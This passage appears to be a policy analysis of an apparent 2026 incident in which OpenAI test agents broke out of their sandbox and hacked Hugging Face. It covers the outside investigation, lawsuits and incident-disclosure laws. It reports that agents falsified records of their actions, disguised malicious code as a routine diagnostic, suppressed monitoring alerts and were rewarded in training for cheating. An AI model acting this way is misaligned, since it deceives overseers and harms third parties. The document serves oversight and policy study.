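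The successful falsifications emerged only during that third visit. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the public report would have drawn on less than a third of the evidence and would not have mentioned the falsifications. OpenAI deserves credit for going further, but the agreement allowed it to refuse.

### An OpenAI model as the investigators' assistant

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take a person more than 30 years to read full-time. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on.

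One of these assistants missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and labeled it a routine diagnostic, and the assistant's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the assistants had lied, but doubted that they would have noticed a lie.

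A model from another developer would have reduced the risk that the assistant was protecting a similar model, but OpenAI would have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did. A less capable model might have made more mistakes, though, so running it alongside GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample would have been a sensible check.

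### Who set the terms

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state on the first page that, in their view, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They worked out the wording of those notes with OpenAI. One note concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

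Critics objected that OpenAI had demanded restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted outsiders to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and they wanted a law to compel companies that refuse to allow this.

The objection is strongest for the questions the agreement left out. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, whether its planned repairs would be enough, or whether the agents had used the board to attack other targets. Most of these questions are about OpenAI's conduct more than the agents'. The company is therefore the only source for its account of its missed warnings, and the investigators did not see that account before publication.

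Within their scope, the findings are specific and unflattering, which suggests that OpenAI made little use of its power to soften them. But the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has since obtained narrower redaction rules for its staff at Anthropic.

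METR had described what it considered a proper investigation on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Its proposal asks for considerably more access than the team received:

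| What METR recommends | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
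| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what caused the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

The last two would help most with prevention. OpenAI's own review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and cheating, and that this behaviour had increased during training. Nobody outside the company has checked these findings. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents even with better security controls, so it matters whether OpenAI has identified the right causes.

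*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal systems for collecting data on near misses as well as accidents. For about two months before the break-in, the agents' message board was a near miss of this kind.

### The states take action

Schneier asked in August why prosecutors hadn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The law generally requires intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agents did something it had tried to prevent. State attorneys general have relied on other laws.

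In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents this as a demand for transparency, but it wrongly describes the experimental model as one OpenAI had released. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on August 24.

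California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on November 16. He argues that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) clarifies that these are cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

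The state wants a court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, or $44 million if it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court-ordered changes would probably matter more than either sum. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

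### Does liability discourage disclosure?

Bonta's case draws heavily on OpenAI's disclosures. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper on how hard capable models are to supervise. A rival with the same problems that published nothing would have given the state less evidence, so its lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to disclose such problems.

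OpenAI continued to share information publicly over the summer. It gave its Black Hat talk after the 15 states had written to it, and it published its technical report two days after Alabama announced its subpoena. However, outside lawyers took part in the investigation, and the security firm CrowdStrike assisted them. This arrangement can help a company keep some findings confidential under legal privilege, so outsiders can't judge how much OpenAI left out.

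Legal pressure can also lead to disclosure. The public appears to have learned the figure of 80 incidents through California's complaint. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements and lacking transparency, so a company that hides an incident while assuring customers that its tests are secure would face greater liability if the truth emerged.

The effect probably depends on whether anyone outside the company knows. After a break-in at another firm, the victim may publish first, as Hugging Face did, so the attacker's developer gains little by waiting. A near miss has no victim to report it. If OpenAI had understood its message board in May and shut it down, it could have warned other laboratories to check their own package stores. But the warning would have given prosecutors evidence of a weakness that had harmed nobody. Courts and regulators could reduce that legal risk by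 treating a prompt, voluntary report as a reason for a smaller penalty, while still holding the company responsible for harm to others.

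## Laws and public commitments on disclosing security practices and incidents

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose some security practices and report some incidents, but the incident reports go mostly to government offices, in confidence. When California sued OpenAI, the company had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to the state, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Companies and governments also made several voluntary promises in late 2026, but these ask for even less disclosure than the laws do.

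### What California makes companies publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these large developers to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff.

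The law doesn't define "unreleased". Anyone can use ChatGPT, for instance, but OpenAI keeps its weights secret. Those weights probably count as unreleased, since the provision would otherwise stop applying to most models on the day they went on sale.

The law also does not say how good the protection must be. An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. But a company has to follow whatever it publishes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low floor because a company can choose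 its own safety plan and only has to be honest about it.

Companies may redact details to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company could withhold the name of its intrusion-detection product, for example, but would have to say that it had removed information of that kind. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

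### Which incidents California hears about

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

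The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for both kinds of report, which members of the public can also use.

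SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, which leaves a large gap. Suppose a foreign spy agency copies an unreleased model's weights in March and nobody gets hurt. The developer doesn't have to report the theft, even though the agency can keep the copy indefinitely. If the agency uses it to attack a hospital in June and patients die, the developer must report the theft, but investigators will have lost three months.

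State officials cited in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) said the July break-in at Hugging Face also fell below the law's threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exemption covers only deception during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions. The officials' reading is defensible, though, because nobody was hurt and it would be hard to prove that the falsified records made a catastrophe materially more likely.

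The public can't see the incident reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised totals. The first total may be zero even if things have gone wrong, because only very serious incidents have to be reported.

### Complaints, but no announced penalties

Nobody has published a count of the reports filed so far, and the attorney general has not announced any penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, the group said that OpenAI had released its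 Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Outsiders can make such accusations because the law requires companies to publish these documents, and anyone can check whether one is missing. They cannot tell when a company has failed to file a confidential incident report.

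California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on older nuisance and consumer-protection laws. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

In August OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier, ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting report, published in November, recommends covering more incidents, cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, and extending whistleblower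 protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to pass most of these changes.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports, because companies don't yet know what caused an incident. Reporting in stages would solve most of this problem, because a company could say within 48 hours what it had seen and explain the cause later. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports.

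The Forum also thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reports. Events in 2026 count against this. AI companies often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. OpenAI promised in September to err towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". That is a better rule than SB 53's, but OpenAI can withdraw it at any time.

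### The European and New York rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against attack and to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

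Under that chapter, a company must set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers its defences should stop, including criminal groups and insiders. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as the theft of its weights, within five days. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. In the spy agency example, the AI Office would hear about the theft in March, even though nobody was hurt.

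The European public may not hear about it at all, because signatories have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive details. The EU's approach therefore gives regulators more information than California's does, but it doesn't guarantee the public as much.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from routers to apps. Its reporting duties began in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn its national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users,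 who can't rely on the other reports to reach them.

A manufacturer would clearly have to report an exploited flaw in a coding assistant that runs on customers' laptops, but not a flaw like EchoLeak, because there was no known attack. Services that run entirely on the developer's servers mostly fall under other EU rules. While the EU was debating the law, dozens of security experts raised concerns about governments holding information on unfixed flaws, as critics of Gold Eagle do now. The final law lets response teams delay passing reports on for security reasons, but manufacturers must still send them.

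Reporting also can't make anyone install a fix. In ENISA's 2026 assessment, 45% of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and said in her announcement that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report any incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers and publish annual reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

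| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
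| Cyber Resilience Act | National response team and ENISA; affected users as well | 24 hours, then 72 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fines would be €300 million and €250 million, while California's fine for a single violation would be at most €1 million. California's law, SB 53, also requires smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents, but it sets penalties only for large developers.

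The federal government could also override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the threat from President Trump's December 2025 order discouraging state regulation of AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### What a useful account of weight security contains

Every company can claim to take security seriously, so a disclosure is useful only if it says which attackers the defences should stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) provides a scale for this. After identifying 38 ways to steal or misuse weights, Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

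| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur working for a few days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker working for a few weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

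The recommended measures for these levels include keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access the weights, and hardening the software through which staff use the model. RAND thought stopping the most capable states would take years of further investment.

With this scale, a company could tell customers in a few sentences which security level it is aiming for, how far it has got, what the main exception is and who checked. For example, a hypothetical developer might say that it aims for SL3 and reached it in June, except on one research system where about 40 employees can still copy the weights. It might add that an outside firm tried to steal the weights in August and found two routes, which engineers have since closed, and that the developer doesn't expect to stop a determined state.

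Companies' public statements about security are usually incomplete. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the model weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The protections mainly targeted sophisticated attackers who didn't work for a state. Anthropic's policy excluded insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights, as well as states that specifically targeted the company. Stating these limits was helpful because readers might otherwise have assumed that the company had reached SL3, a security level meant to stop insiders.

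Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Readers can't tell from these recommendations which level Google has reached. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 was vaguer. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the company promised tighter controls over model weights, but readers can't judge an improvement without knowing how loose the controls were before.

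Outside assessments suggest that companies have become less open overall. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The index changed some of its criteria between those years, so harder questions may explain part of the fall. In its latest AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points, KQED reports. Both indexes rely largely on what companies say about themselves, so a company could score well and still have weights that are easy to steal.

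### Should a company publish its weak points?

Some security details clearly help attackers. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, and disclosing that this limit exists does little harm, but publishing the number could make it ineffective. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief who copies 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours. If an alarm goes off above one megabyte a second, a thief who knows the threshold can stay just below it and finish in about 12 days, while one who doesn't know it risks setting off the alarm.

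It is harder to decide whether to disclose a known weakness that takes months to repair. If the imaginary developer names the research system where 40 people can copy the weights, spies will know whom to bribe. If it says nothing, customers and investors can't press it to fix the problem, and its managers may prefer to spend the money on the next model. A capable spy agency may already know which staff have access. If so, secrecy mostly hides the problem from people who would demand a repair.

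The best evidence that disclosure puts useful pressure on companies comes from laws that make them notify people whose personal data they have lost. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared US states before and after they adopted such laws. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. This effect is modest, and part of it may have come from customers cancelling their cards rather than companies improving their security. Stolen model weights can't be cancelled like a card, so disclosure laws for weight theft would help only by pressing companies to improve their security.

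A sensible compromise is to publish the security target, the attackers it excludes and the date of the last outside test, while keeping thresholds, product names and the location of unfixed weaknesses private. SB 53's redaction rules allow this, but they also let a company hide an embarrassing failure by calling it a security matter. Readers can't tell that kind of redaction from a legitimate one.

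### Confidential audits

An independent auditor could tell the difference by reading the unredacted framework and testing the defences in confidence. The auditor would give the company a full list of weaknesses, and the public would get a short statement of the level achieved, the systems covered and the number of serious problems still open. Spies would learn little from the statement, and the company would still have to explain a bad result.

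California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required third-party audits, but SB 53 did not. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for such audits. CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that one creates a framework for independent audits and the other creates a state register of auditors, with standards for their independence. Illinois has gone further and passed the first US law that requires third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Some members of Congress want a similar national requirement.

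Auditors who depend on AI companies for work may be too lenient with them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The November report therefore suggests that the state license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that independent testing should continue through training, development and deployment. Testing during the early stages matters for the security of model weights, because a thief can steal them long before a model goes on sale.

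Audits have other drawbacks. An auditor, like a clearinghouse, would be a tempting target, and its files would need to be protected as well as the model weights. Few people can imitate a state-backed attacker, and many of them work for governments or for the AI companies. The public would also learn almost nothing from a bare "pass", so the published statement has to specify which attackers the auditor considered.

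### What the voluntary promises oblige anyone to reveal

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the meeting as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight, and NPR notes that the agreement is nonbinding. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives January 31, 2027, as the date for minimum standards on internal controls.

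Companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit against. The deadlines announced so far are for hiring auditors, not publishing their findings, so a company can keep its promise without telling the public anything about its security. The accord could still lead to useful disclosure if the January standards require a public summary.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories undertake to share alerts about serious incidents and support outside testing "where appropriate". But The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines. A signatory could therefore wait three months to send an alert without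 clearly breaking its commitment.

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, according to Axios. The governments have not published rules on which incidents they must report or how quickly, and the public has no right to see messages sent through the channel.

Even so, the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government, and a prompt, credible explanation could stop them from retaliating. But the US government can explain only what it knows. OpenAI took several days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and even then SB 53 didn't require it to report the attack. To use such a channel in time, a government therefore needs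 companies to tell it about escapes within hours, including those that have hurt nobody.
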